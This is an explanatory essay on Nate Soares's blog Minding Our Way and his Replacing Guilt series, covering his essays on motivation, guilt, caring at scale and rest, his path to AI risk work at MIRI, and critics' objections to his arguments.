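# Minding Our Way: Nate Soares's essays on motivation, choice and AI risk

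## The blog, its author and how he came to AI risk

Minding Our Way is the personal blog of Nate Soares, an American software engineer who became an AI researcher. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Most of the blog is about motivation: how people choose what to work on, why they fail to do it, and how they treat themselves afterwards. Its core is Replacing Guilt, a series of about forty essays. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares described "personal growth and mindhacking" as a frequent subject of the blog. Mindhacking means deliberately changing one's own mental habits.

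The blog goes back to about 2014, and its busiest known period was 2015 and early 2016. One questioner in that June 2015 session mentioned Soares's recent "should" series, which is the second part of Replacing Guilt. Near the end of Replacing Guilt, Soares wrote that it had taken him nearly a year, so he must have finished it by the middle of 2016, at a rate of roughly one essay every nine days. It is unclear whether he still adds to the blog. It remains his personal site in 2026, but the later dates associated with Replacing Guilt are for republications.

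Two overlapping communities, effective altruism and LessWrong, have read and reprinted the essays. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. LessWrong is a forum for people who want to reason more accurately, and it grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Many members of both worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *Taking the reins at MIRI* (2015), Soares told LessWrong's readers that their community had played a key role in the institute's history.

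### Soares at MIRI

Soares attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while he was an engineer at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. He left Google in 2014 and spent a little over a year as a research fellow. Soares (2015) recounts in *Introductions* that he wrote a dozen papers in that time, half of them as primary author. Six of the papers went into the technical agenda that MIRI prepared for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI.

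In *MIRI's New Executive Director*, Krakovna (2015) announced on 11 May that Soares would succeed Luke Muehlhauser as head of MIRI. Soares took over on 1 June, so he wrote much of Replacing Guilt while running a nonprofit.

He held the post until 2023, when MIRI made public communication a higher priority than technical research. MIRI tried out Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Soares as president from February, and made the change official in June. Soares wrote at the time that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, though growing public attention to AI had begun to change this. He was still president in October 2026, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). By then he was best known for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky.

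### From redesigning government to AI risk

Soares described how he came to AI risk in *On saving the world*, the last post of a productivity sequence he wrote for LessWrong. He was still at Google and had agreed with MIRI since July 2013, so the post dates from the second half of 2013 or early 2014. It isn't part of Replacing Guilt, and he warns readers that it contains no techniques, but it shows the purpose of that later series.

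He grew up Catholic in a village of about 1,200 people. On his eighth birthday he asked his priest how to reaffirm his faith, and the fuss that the adults made confused him. If they believed that God had told them what to do, why were they not out helping the sick and the dying? He concluded that a lot of people hold beliefs they are unwilling to act on. (He has tried not to be one of them. Gioino reports that Soares, who thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years.)

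At fourteen, Soares learned how the government of the United States works. He had assumed that very clever people had carefully tuned it, but it looked to him like "an arbitrary, clunky monstrosity". He had been programming for about a year and a half and judged the constitution much as a programmer judges code. Because he expected a ninth-grader's improvements to backfire, he first proposed a system in which people could test many changes in parallel and adopt the ones that worked. One commenter later pointed out that the American states were supposed to do this, and doubted that they ever had.

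Around this time he decided to save the world, though he did not believe he would succeed. In 2005 a teacher gave the plan direction by introducing him to the book *Ishmael*. He then stopped thinking about how to repair government and began designing an ideal social system, or more exactly, an imperfect one that would ratchet towards the ideal even when its members were greedy and apathetic. He had no way to test his designs. He repeatedly declared one perfect, found a fatal flaw months later, and realised that he had half seen the flaw all along and explained it away.

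Soares studied economics and computer science in Washington, D.C., attempted three startups and took a job at Google. After work he wrote a book proposing low-cost government reforms and built a website, simplifience, to teach people to see the world as something they could change.

Research for the website kept leading him to LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, put what he was trying to say better than he could. There he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves so fast that they soon far exceed human abilities. He was easy to convince in some respects, because he already thought that societies fail at coordination and that little can hold back a strong intelligence. He had a vague notion that an AI would seek out good values by itself, but he soon dropped it. He was more shaken to realize that in nearly a decade he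 had never asked whether better government was the best way to improve the world, and that existential risk "had never even crossed my mind".

So he dropped the plan and spent many months starting again. He knew he owed the new idea to Yudkowsky and was biased towards Yudkowsky's view of it. He also tried to watch for attractive stories and for arguments that rely entirely on enormous stakes. By July 2013 he had come to agree with MIRI's conclusions. The post describes these precautions but does not set out the arguments that convinced him, so a sceptic can learn from it how Soares changed his mind but very little about whether he was right to. The change also suited him. He had been struggling to convince the world of strange, unpolished ideas, and now he needed only to read mathematics textbooks and get good at logic and decision theory, which he found "joyfully easy" by comparison.

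Towards the end he lists what he left out: "cycles of guilt at being unproductive followed by lingering depression", constant doubt about whether he had picked the best path or the easiest one, and a year in which he burned out and dismissed the whole idea. He studied abroad, got into a healthier state of mind, and then picked everything back up.

*Replacing Guilt* (So8res, 2022), which Soares published under his forum name, aims to replace guilt-based motivation (acting mainly to escape or prevent bad feelings about oneself) with intrinsic motivation (acting because one wants the outcome). He wants fewer Netflix binges and less misery after them. He had been through a similar cycle himself, which gives him some authority on the subject, but one man's recovery, with nothing to compare it to, is thin evidence that the same methods will work for others.

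### A million people trying

In the post's best-known argument, Soares writes that if one person's chance of saving the world is one in a million, "there had better be a million people trying."

At least one member of a group can be likely to succeed even when each member will almost certainly fail. Suppose a million people each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding, where *p* is one in a million. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which is about 1/*e*, or 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. With three million people, it would be about 95 percent.

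It is still a poor bet for any one person. Someone who joins the million makes a difference only if all the others fail, and so raises the overall chance of success by about 0.37 in a million. Whether that justifies a life's work depends on how much is at stake, and Soares had just said to be wary of arguments from high stakes.

Earlier in the post he frames the odds differently, suggesting that there may be a one-in-a-million *person* who can succeed, and who will never try if everyone is discouraged by the odds. The number then reflects our ignorance of who has the ability, and trying is partly a way to find out. People who discover that they don't have it can stop and help somebody else. Soares expected to do this himself, by earning money and giving it away, if he turned out to be no use as a researcher.

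Both versions are weaker if the attempts share a flaw. Suppose the approach everybody takes has only a one in ten chance of being workable at all, and each person's overall chance of success is still one in a million. The chance that at least one of a million people succeeds is then just under 10 percent, and adding more people can't raise it above 10 percent. If the attempts either all succeed or all fail, a million people have the same chance as one. Soares's own youth is a fair example, since a million bright teenagers redesigning governments could all have overlooked existential risk, as he did.

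In the 2015 question session Soares granted that no single team was very likely to solve AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems act as people intend. He argued for funding more teams. He compared alignment to nuclear containment, where low odds for each research group would be a reason to fund "a few different containment groups". The argument depends on the groups taking different approaches. MIRI hedged this way on a small scale in 2023, when its board gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon separate research budgets because they disagreed about which technical directions were most promising.

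Attempts that can do harm are a worse problem. Suppose each one also carries a one-in-a-million risk of irreversible disaster, and whichever event comes first settles the matter. A million attempts then end in rescue 43 percent of the time, in disaster 43 percent of the time, and in neither 14 percent of the time. If disaster is ten times as likely per attempt, rescue comes first in only 9 percent of cases. Adding people makes a decisive outcome more likely, but it doesn't improve the odds that the outcome is good.

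A commenter on *On saving the world* raised this worry, using communism as the example. The commenter had thought as a child that communism ought to work, and would have bet time and effort on it as a young adult of the period. The commenter concluded that it is better to do small things one at a time and rely on society to muddle along. Another reader answered that communism also shows how powerful some ideas can be. The two differ less than they seem to, because the first commenter conceded that the cautious policy assumes society will keep muddling along, and that one could make a good case against this assumption.

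Soares rejects the assumption in the case of AI. In 2015, a questioner asked how he could tell that MIRI's work was not harmful on balance, since its published ideas might help others build unsafe systems. Soares replied that the default path leads almost entirely to such systems anyway. He argued that research that speeds them up mostly makes failure happen sooner, but also creates some chance of success. This follows if the default is as bad as he thinks. If AI had a reasonable chance of going well without MIRI, speeding up unsafe systems would put that chance at risk. Losing time does harm even on his own view, because he considered global coordination the other possible path to safety, and governments need years to coordinate.

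### The plan of Replacing Guilt and its later editions

Anyone who accepts odds like these will probably fail, and needs a way to keep working without treating failure as a crime. Soares tries to supply one in Replacing Guilt, which opens with two preliminary essays. "Half-assing it with everything you've got" introduces the quality target, his term for exactly the quality that one's actual goal requires, and urges readers to use their full strength to hit it quickly. "Failing with abandon" is about people who miss a target and then give up entirely.

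Thirty-eight essays follow, in five arcs. "Fighting for something" deals with the restless guilt of people who suspect that they are not doing what matters. Soares argues, against nihilists, that people can care about things larger than themselves. "Drop your obligations" asks readers where they would put their efforts if there were nothing they felt they "should" do. He thinks anyone who still cares strongly at that point is well on the way to managing without guilt. "Half monkey, half god" is the most practical arc. Soares argues that people are limited creatures who do better by experimenting with the obstacles in their way than by berating themselves, and that exhausting yourself is not a virtue. "The dark world" is about drawing motivation from the broken state of the world, which for Soares includes choosing "bad" over "worse" without suffering and accepting that one may lose. "Fire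 within" describes states of mind in which guilt seems alien, including the three "dubious virtues" of desperation, recklessness and defiance. Soares concludes that we will be measured only by what actually happens, so once we have learned from the past, we have no reason to torment ourselves over it.

Gianluca Truda, a podcast host, read the series aloud with Soares's permission and had begun to release the essays as separate episodes by 2020. The complete recording, *Replacing Guilt* (Truda and Soares, 2021), came out on 25 June 2021 and runs to more than five and a half hours. "The dark world" takes up 93 minutes of it and "Drop your obligations" takes up 27.

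The AI Alignment Forum edition is dated 2 March 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum has its own copy, *Replacing Guilt*, with the same introduction and a note that the essays first appeared on Minding Our Way. The Alignment Forum edition also lists several related pieces, including an older essay, "On Caring", about how to care for more people than anyone can feel for.

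## Caring about the world without obligation

"On Caring" opens with Soares's observation that he can barely feel the difference between large numbers. If someone told him that a million Earths would fit inside the star Sirius, he would feel almost the same as if they had said a billion. His feelings about people, which he calls his "care-o-meter", have the same limitation, and he says they reach their limit at about 150 people. When hundreds of millions of people are in need, he cannot feel hundreds of millions of times what he feels for one.

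Soares's next premise is a moral one, that a death is a tragedy whatever its cause, and no smaller because he was far away, never heard of it or could not have helped. If that is right, the numbers matter even when nobody can feel them. So he advises people to work out how much they care about one case, multiply by the number of cases, and trust the answer over their gut feeling. Just as courage is doing the right thing while afraid, he says, caring is doing the right thing without the feeling. He also says that prominent altruists have the same care-o-meters as everyone else but have learned to distrust them. He gives no evidence for this claim, but his argument does not depend on it.

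Scope insensitivity is psychologists' term for the failure of feelings to grow with the numbers involved. The standard evidence is a survey from the early 1990s by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The student blogger Macic, in *"On caring" review*, found the near-identical sums astounding and began to doubt many of his past decisions.

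The first group's answer works out at four cents a bird and the last group's at less than a twentieth of a cent. But nobody had to pay, and each person heard only one number, with nothing to compare it to. People may have named what they would give to a good cause involving birds rather than a price for a given number of birds. The survey is good evidence that such answers don't track the numbers involved, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

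### From one bird to thousands

In Soares's own example, a college student named Daniel meets a fundraiser shortly after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel imagines finding an oiled bird on the beach that he could probably save with three minutes of washing. He decides that he would give the three minutes, or $3 for someone else to do it. Then he multiplies by the "thousands and thousands" of oiled birds and concludes, with growing horror, that saving them is worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000 to him.

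Soares does not say how many birds he means, but at $3 each, $50,000 corresponds to about 16,700. Washing that many at three minutes each would take 833 hours. That would be hard work, nearly fourteen hours a day for two months.

Daniel then reasons that if oiled birds matter this much, hunger, war and the future of humanity must matter far more, and his time and money are limited. He concludes that he could do so much more good elsewhere with the same money that he won't pay even the original $3, though he still thinks a bird is worth more than that.

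The multiplication assumes that each bird matters as much as the one before, which is hard to deny, since the ten-thousandth bird doesn't suffer less because Daniel has already washed 9,999. But Daniel's time becomes harder to give up. He would barely miss three minutes of an afternoon, but by the eight-hundredth hour he might lose his degree. So he can consistently spend three minutes washing one bird and refuse to spend 833 hours washing 16,700. The $50,000 is therefore a poor measure of what he would pay, even if he ignores other causes. It is more useful as a reminder that the spill is thousands of times as bad as what happened to the bird at his feet.

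It is also unclear whether the first $3 pays for the bird's survival or for Daniel's comfort in not having walked past. If it pays for comfort, he has no reason to pay more when there are more birds. Soares has Daniel look inward and find that he values the bird itself. Introspection may not be reliable enough to show this, though Soares can fairly answer that feelings are most trustworthy on the small scale they evolved for.

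A critical response, *On ‘On Caring’*, challenges the habit of multiplying. Its writer is sceptical of utilitarian quantification and, other things being equal, is indifferent between living in a world of 800 million people and one of 80 billion. This is a view about how many people there should be, and someone can hold it and still think that rescuing a thousand drowning people is far better than rescuing one. It is a stronger objection to another part of Soares's case, where he counts the quadrillions of future people whose existence may depend on what we do now.

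The critic also denies that all deaths are equally tragic, and finds the death of a child from a preventable disease much worse than that of an 80-year-old who dies peacefully in their sleep. Multiplication still works if one gives different deaths different weights. The critic's last objection, which is harder to answer, is that a person could also spend a whole life on mathematics, novels or music and find it not enough, so it seems odd to put one goal above all the others. Daniel can estimate how large the problem is by multiplying birds, but he can't use that method to decide how much of his life to spend on problems.

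### What a life costs and what it is worth

In *The value of a life* (2015), Soares uses a fable to explain why Daniel refuses to pay $3 for something worth more than $3. A dragon comes to a village of people who never age and demands gold from each villager every year, in proportion to how long they have lived. It eats those who cannot pay. The villagers dig for gold with their bare hands and lose ten people in the first year and fifty in the second. In the third year, they take time away from digging to hunt, grow strong and make tools. They lose a hundred people that year, but only two the next.

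Centuries later the village has become a civilization with farms, plays and films. The plays and films exist only because they raise morale enough to bring in more gold than they cost. Saving a life costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets, so Alice concludes that a life is *worth* a thousand trips to the cinema. Bob is outraged and says nobody can put a price on life. Soares thinks Alice is right about the price of a life and Bob is right about its value. The villagers must trade films against lives at this rate if they want to save as many people as possible, but the rate reflects the dragon's tax. Without the dragon, they would give up far more than a thousand trips to the cinema to save a friend.

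He then offers a real-world version, in which a button has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a random person and somebody offers $10 for each press. Soares says to press it and give the money to charity. A million presses would kill one person on average and raise $10 million. If saving a life costs $5,000, which fits his "few thousand dollars", that money would save 2,000 people. He estimates that driving a car for a year carries the same risk as a hundred presses.

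The arithmetic is sound, but it treats killing one person and failing to save another as the same kind of loss, and the person at risk hasn't consented. Soares dismisses people who refuse on principle as having "convoluted reasons". However, the distinction between price and worth doesn't depend on the button. A hospital that cannot fund every treatment must also limit what it spends per patient, but that doesn't mean its patients are worth only that much. Soares wants people to keep both figures in mind, because the gap between them measures how bad the world's situation is.

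### The Stamp Collector

All of this assumes that people can care about birds and strangers, and not merely about their own feelings. Soares defends the assumption in "The Stamp Collector", an allegory from the Replacing Guilt series. A robot is offered various trinkets and always picks whatever will leave it with the most stamps. Some philosophers discover that its program has access to the world only through sensors and an internal model. They decide that the robot can't really be after stamps, since stamps are outside its head, and that it must be trying to raise the stamp *counter* inside its head.

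Soares finds two mistakes here. The philosophers imagine a little person inside the machine who can reach the counter but not the stamps, when in fact the program has no more privileged access to one than to the other. They also explain the robot's choices by appeal to another choice, and so explain nothing. A real explanation describes a mechanism:

1. The program builds a model of the world from its sensor data, including the number of stamps it holds.
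2. For each available action, it predicts how many stamps it would then have.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

This procedure doesn't aim to raise the counter. Soares grants that one could build a machine that does, but one could tell the two apart by offering to raise the counter without adding any stamps. The robot in the story declines. The philosophers then defend their theory by inventing "stampyness", a hidden reward the robot must get from declining, and, when that fails too, "micro-stampyness". They make the same argument about people, insisting that when someone gives to charity, or a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, a tiny pleasure in choosing must have outweighed everything else.

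The allegory refutes one common argument for universal selfishness by showing that my motives can all be in my head without all being *about* my head. But it leaves open whether people are built like the robot. Some human behaviour looks like tampering with the counter, such as taking drugs to feel better about a life that has not improved. One reader pointed out that people give more to charity when others are watching, which suggests that reputation is part of the motive. Another asked whether Soares was writing about psychology or AI, because nobody had yet worked out how to make an AI system's goals track the world in this way.

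In "You're allowed to fight for something", Soares tries the test on people. You live alone in the woods with a dog you have raised from a puppy. A psychologist offers to shoot the dog, erase your memory of the offer, alter your perceptions so that you go on seeing the dog exactly as before, and give you a dollar. Soares says most people refuse, though accepting would be the better choice if only pleasure mattered. The case resembles Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about whether one would plug into a lifetime of simulated happiness.

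A defender of selfishness can answer that people refuse because agreeing would feel horrible for a moment. This may be true of some people, but if the defender gives the same kind of answer in every possible case, the theory no longer rules anything out. Soares makes this point about the word "want", which can't distinguish stargazing for fun from volunteering for others if it covers whatever people do.

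### Something larger, and not quite knowing what

Being able to care about strangers is not a reason to do so. In "Caring about something larger than yourself", Soares describes a friend who claimed to care only about people close to him, yet made internet privacy a high priority. When pressed, he admitted that he cared about everyone's freedom, then hastily explained that this gave him a pleasant feeling. Soares thinks people like this confuse caring with affection. He too feels more for his friends than for strangers, and bristles at people who annoy him.

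But he also has a quieter sense that it is unfair to care less about someone because of an accident of time and place. When the two conflict, he sides with fairness, because the tribal feelings seem to him like leftovers of evolution and fairness seems like what he really values. He knows this argument isn't conclusive, since evolution also produced his sense of fairness, and another person could examine the same conflict and give up fairness instead. To readers who make the same choice as he does but find people hard to like, he suggests seeing others as they would see a frightened puppy that snaps when cornered.

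In "You don't get to know what you're fighting for", Soares says that his approval of some feelings over others comes from the same blind process as the feelings. He therefore expects human values to be complicated and is suspicious of anyone who claims to know theirs exactly. If an old friend ate a sandwich that changed his preferences so that he wanted only to stare at a white wall, Soares would press a button to change him back, even though the friend was now content. A simple rule of satisfying whatever preferences people have cannot explain this choice.

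Soares concludes that there is no objective morality "writ on a tablet between the galaxies", but that people can still be wrong about what they care about. He thinks he does not need to know his final destination, because preventing disease and human extinction is plainly in the right direction. This modesty is hard to reconcile with "On Caring", because if Daniel is unsure what a bird is worth to him, multiplying that value by 16,700 multiplies the uncertainty too. Soares can tolerate this uncertainty when one problem is clearly worse than another, but not when the comparison is close.

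### Hitting the quality target

Knowing roughly what they want also helps people decide how hard to try. "Half-assing it with everything you've got" gives the example of a student with a term paper due, who could get an A with moderate effort or write a much better paper with a great deal of effort. Slackers resent the assignment and do as little as they can. Tryers aim for the highest quality they can reach, and some feel guilty even about an A. Soares thinks both have let the teacher's grading scale distract them from their own purposes.

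A student's quality target depends on why they are taking the class. It may be below an F for someone who has already passed, or well above an A for someone who wants to master the subject. Either way, the aim is to reach the target with the least effort, while leaving a safety margin because people underestimate how long work takes. Soares applies this to rescues as well. After pulling someone from a burning building, a rescuer eventually stops improving that person's chances and goes back for somebody else.

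"Moving towards the goal" has a related warning for altruists who ask what "high impact" things they could do. Like a teacher's grading scale, impact in general can become a stand-in for a goal that nobody has named. Soares tells them to pick a definite problem, such as ending ageing, and ask why they can't solve it tomorrow. If they lack money, knowledge or allies, they can ask why they can't get those tomorrow, and continue until they reach something they can start the next day. Mixing random chemicals in a lab coat would look like direct work on ageing but achieve nothing, while earning money first might be real progress.

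A student can stop working once they reach their quality target, but the idea is much less of a relief to someone whose goal is to end poverty, because they will never reach the target. Soares accepts that in such cases one pushes as far as possible.

### Dropping the "should"

Three essays deal with the feeling of being obliged to push oneself. In "'Should' considered harmful", a person wakes up ill and thinks, "I should go to the pharmacy." They then seem to have two options: make a tiresome trip or be a bad person. Soares suggests saying instead that the medicine would make the day at work easier. This states the reason for going and makes staying at home an option with drawbacks rather than something shameful. He thinks people who say "should" often give every alternative a value of minus infinity, which prevents them from comparing the alternatives. Changing "I should finish this paper"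 to "I need to finish this paper" does not help, because it also hides the alternatives.

He goes further in *Not because you "should"*, advising people never to treat a "should" as a reason. A friend of his could not make herself clean her room, and feared it would stay dirty if she stopped forcing herself. Soares replied that she would either find she did not mind the mess, so there was no problem, or find that part of her wanted a clean room, and could then work with that part. He applies the same reasoning to someone torn between buying ice cream and giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. If they feel only relief on dropping the obligation, they did not care about helping, but if they worry that they will never help anyone, they have found a desire to help that they can weigh against the ice cream.

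Soares concedes that some people will give less once they stop yielding to social pressure. But he expects that charity loses far more to resentment, and that most people who rebel will return more committed. He offers no figures for these predictions.

"Your 'shoulds' are not a duty" describes what remains without obligation. Soares imagines a computer with complete knowledge of your brain printing out what you truly should do. He thinks the printout would read like "a recipe for building a utopia" rather than the list of chores most people expect, and would include nothing psychologically impossible. His model is Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children to safety during the Holocaust. The Nazis captured and tortured her, but she escaped and returned to the work. Soares says he doesn't know what she felt, but he imagines that she was afraid and saw returning as an honour.

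### Duties that bind anyway

The problem with the messy-room argument is that its example involves only one person. Suppose a father is behind on child support and stops forcing himself to pay. If he feels only relief, there is no problem under Soares's first branch, but the child still goes without. Some duties seem to bind people whatever they want, and people with no wish to fulfil such duties need them most.

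In *The missing mood about EA guilt*, Ajeya Cotra makes this objection to anti-guilt advice among effective altruists, without naming Soares. Cotra, an AI researcher whose work is motivated largely by a sense of moral obligation, points out that almost everyone thinks some people are doing wrong some of the time. Such people "need to start doing the right thing", not search for their "true values". Cotra compares the advice to telling a Catholic priest tormented by lust to listen to both the part of him that wants sex and the part that wants to abstain. An atheist friend could support him in his vows or tell him that Catholicism is false, but offering him motivational advice would dodge the question.

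The best reply the essays support is that the child's hunger still gives the father a reason to act, even without the threat of being a bad person. That reason may count for more once he stops thinking about whether he is one. He may also be wrong in thinking he doesn't care, since Soares thinks people do not simply decide what they value. And other people who care about the child can make him support the child, whatever he feels.

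This covers most fathers, but not one who understands everything, cares about none of it and can avoid being caught. Soares can oppose him but cannot consistently say that he is failing a duty. People who deny that morality is written in the stars need not accept that limit, because Cotra denies it too and still believes that some people must simply do better. The essays are more convincing as advice to conscientious people, who already want to do right and are getting in their own way.

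Even for them, Cotra disputes the prediction that less guilt leads to more good. She says that without a sense of obligation she would have avoided ambitious and frightening work and taken up something like teaching Pilates. She also doubts that Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, or the anti-slavery campaigner John Woolman would have done more had they felt less guilt. Her examples, like Soares's friends, are individual cases, and guilt may well motivate some people and paralyse others.

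### How much morality demands

Effective altruists have long argued over whether morality can be too demanding. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Cotra quotes, prefers moderate standards, strictly enforced. He thinks people must not commit adultery or hate those who have done them no wrong, and should give prudently to the deserving poor, but don't have to give away everything or love total strangers. On this view, Daniel went wrong when he made every problem his own.

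On the other side, the philosopher Carlsmith's *Care and demandingness* (2021) questions the habit of rejecting moral claims because they would require too much. People don't reason this way about their own interests. If expensive treatment would save your legs, and on reflection you would rather have your legs than the money, the expense is no evidence that you are better off without treatment. Carlsmith allows that moral obligation might work differently, but the more morality resembles caring about things in general, the less reason there is to expect a guarantee that it will never require too much.

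Soares's view of care is close to Carlsmith's, although Soares drops the language of obligation. He denies that anyone must share his outlook to be a good person, and in *The value of a life* he calls pledging 10 percent of one's income an achievement "worthy of great acclaim". Yet he also wants altruists to feel the desperation of someone who would gladly spend a lifetime on the world's hundredth-biggest problem but has 99 bigger ones to deal with first. Having no duty to solve these problems does not make life much easier for someone who wants to solve them all. The limits Soares sets depend on what people can sustain. The villagers in the fable could not save their friends by digging until their fingers bled. Their losses fell only after they spent a hard year on food and tools, and Soares's moral is that "you must care for yourself before you care for others".

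## Dealing with guilt, failure and a world in bad shape

People who have dropped their "shoulds" and know what they want to do still fail to do it. Soares suspects that most guilt comes from this gap between what people want to do and what they actually do. For example, a student decides to turn off the television and sleep so she won't be tired in class, then finds herself watching the next episode.

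In "Don't steer with guilt", Soares compares guilt to a threat. A tribesman swears to break the legs of anyone who steals his food. If the threat works, nobody steals and he never has to break a leg. Another tribesman, who threatens anyone who looks at him funny, may end up fighting every day. Soares thinks people attach guilt to futures they want to avoid, and that this works when those futures never arrive. The prospect of guilt about kidnapping a baby works perfectly, because people never kidnap one. But if a student feels guilty every week about watching television, the threat is failing.

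This inference is a little quick. Drivers pay speeding fines every day, but traffic might still be much faster without them. Suppose the student would binge five nights a week if she felt no guilt, and binges only once because she dreads it. She then avoids four bad nights and has one miserable morning. If guilt only brings her down from five nights to four, she has four miserable mornings and avoids one bad night. Frequent guilt is a good reason to suspect that the threat isn't working, but she can't be sure unless she knows what she would do without it.

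Soares has a better argument, which is that guilt about not working makes it harder to work. This produces more guilt, and the spiral can end in depression. He says from experience that frantic, guilty work is no more productive than work people want to do, even without counting the collapses it leads to. When a failure keeps happening, he recommends experimenting instead of feeling guilty.

### One evening of television

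Suppose the student plans to watch one episode and be asleep by eleven, but notices after the third that it is a quarter past midnight. Many people would decide the night is lost and keep watching until four. Soares (2015), in *Failing with abandon*, tells them they can say "dang!" and still miss the target by as little as possible. The student may also decide she would rather keep watching. But she should remember that she set the target herself, since people who miss a target often start treating it as an order from an unjust authority.

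Dieting researchers found a similar pattern. In *Restrained and Unrestrained Eating* (1975), Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave some students milkshakes before a supposed ice cream tasting. Students who didn't usually restrict their eating ate less ice cream after the milkshakes, but habitual dieters ate more.

The next morning the student feels vaguely guilty. Following "Shifting guilt", she asks what she would rather have done. "Been more responsible" is too vague, but "turned it off at eleven and slept" is specific enough. Then she applies the test of the messy room and asks whether it would be all right never to bother about bedtime again. If part of her protests, she keeps asking why until she gets past "because I'd be a bad person" to something she wants, such as staying awake in a class she enjoys. She also checks that what she asks of herself is possible. If she still feels guilty,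 she should direct the guilt at her habit of late-night watching rather than at last night, because she can still change the habit.

"Update from the suckerpunch" deals with the moment when someone realises the harm a mistake has done. Soares had once loosely arranged for a girlfriend to come round at nine. He let an earlier engagement overrun without calling her, and got home at eleven to find her sitting worried on the bed. It felt like a punch in the gut, because he saw at once that her distress was far worse than the slight awkwardness of stepping out to phone. He wants people to keep that reaction and learn everything they can from it immediately, but he has never found a use for the days of regret that can follow.

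If the guilt lingers, the student can try the exercise in "Be a new homunculus". A homunculus is the little person people wrongly imagine steering the body from inside the head. The student closes her eyes, opens them and pretends she has just arrived in this body. A newcomer doesn't need to defend the previous occupant's choices, or take a pointless trip because that occupant bought a non-refundable ticket. She writes down the habit behind the guilt, spends a timed five minutes thinking of ways to change it, and then dismisses the guilt.

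She then looks for whatever set off the binge, tries a change and records the result. If she binges again, she has learned that this fix doesn't work. She may also decide that the habit isn't worth fixing. Soares points out that five minutes a day adds up to thirty hours a year. A three-hour binge every week would take up 156 hours a year, which is probably worth some effort to prevent, but she could accept two binges a year so that she can attend to something else.

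This method works better in the television example than in the one about the girlfriend on the bed. Visible remorse tells an injured person that the offender understands and cares, and somebody who announces after ten seconds that he has learned his lesson looks much like somebody who doesn't care. Soares admits that some people want to see penance, but he prefers friends and lovers who don't, and he thinks the method is worth the social drawbacks for him. A phone call next time would certainly do the girlfriend more good than his moping, but until then she has to trust that he will call.

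### Where the choice was

Soares (2015), in *Where coulds go*, argues that people blame themselves for the wrong decision. When someone plays the computer game Civilization until four in the morning, he places the choice at the moment they decided whether to play at all, rather than at turn 347, when they think they could have stopped. For someone who regularly explodes at an irritating acquaintance, the moment to act comes five minutes earlier, when they can still leave calmly. Soares treats reading an engaging book as a single action that takes him five to twenty hours, so he doesn't feel terrible about not stopping halfway. He advises people to plan as though they had no willpower.

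So the student should ask whether to start an episode at ten o'clock on a weeknight. This seems to contradict the advice to stop at a quarter past midnight, which assumes that she can stop then. She can tell which advice applies from what she has done on past nights. If she kept watching only because she thought the night was already lost, noticing the mistake may be enough. If she has told herself to stop on ten different nights and never managed it, she needs to decide before she starts watching.

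Good experimental evidence supports deciding earlier. In *A Stitch in Time* (2016), Angela Duckworth and colleagues randomly assigned students different ways of pursuing a study goal. Students who removed temptations from their surroundings were more likely to reach their goals than students who tried to resist temptation directly. In the experiment with college students, they also felt less tempted, which partly explained their success. The goals lasted only a week, so people may still drift back to their old surroundings over time.

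Soares generalises the point in "Not yet gods". People feel guilty for failing to drop a habit without any practice, though nobody feels guilty for failing to cure Alzheimer's disease with a snap of the fingers, because they misjudge what they could have done about the habit. He calls people monkeys, meaning animals with little control over much of their own behaviour, and says in "Residing in the mortal realm" that past failures are only information about what to do next. "The best you can" applies the same acceptance of human limits to choosing what to do. Soares warns that people who search for the very best action can become like film heroes, who focus on one task until it seems to be all that matters. The crew in *The Martian* spends billions of dollars to save one man, when the money could have gone to curing diseases.

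### Rest as part of the work

People have limits and need rest, and Soares objects to treating it as a reward for finishing. In "Rest in motion" he recalls thinking that he would relax once he had done the laundry, bought shoes and fixed the bugs in his code. Every new email felt like an injury because it delayed his rest. Since laundry and bugs never end, he suggests thinking of work as several endless streams, with rest as one of them, and moving along them all at a sustainable speed. Similarly, a shopper on a tight budget would do better to set the food budget once than to agonise over every purchase.

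He also claims that activity is people's natural state, since almost everyone finds inaction boring and takes up hobbies. In *Rest In Motion*, a blog post named after the essay, Rathi (2025) goes further and says that working harder gives him more energy than resting does. Hobbies are weak evidence for Soares's claim because people choose them. Somebody who enjoys climbing may still find paperwork exhausting, and Soares's picture fits much better for people who like most of their work.

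In "Working yourself ragged is not a virtue", Soares describes programmers who believe each Friday that one more late night will put the project back on schedule. They maximise how much they do today, when they want to maximise how much they do over time. He compares this to sprinting at the start of a marathon. Someone who works 70 hours a week for three weeks and then spends a week in bed works 210 hours, while someone who works a steady 55 hours a week works 220 over the same four weeks. But if the first person needed only half a week to recover, they would come out ahead with 245. The argument therefore depends on how badly a person crashes, and Soares sets no limit on hours. He tells people to do as much as they can without constantly harming themselves, and to learn the difference between soreness and strain.

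In "Self compassion", Soares asks readers to remember a time when guilt overwhelmed them and to imagine their own child in the same position. Most would want to protect and reassure the child, and he asks whether they can feel that way about themselves. To show that self-compassion doesn't require making excuses, he describes a recruit at a wartime boot camp who badly wants to serve but is depressed, gets up slightly too late each day and is going to fail. Readers can feel warmth towards this recruit and still see that the recruit's performance isn't good enough.

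### Explanations and excuses

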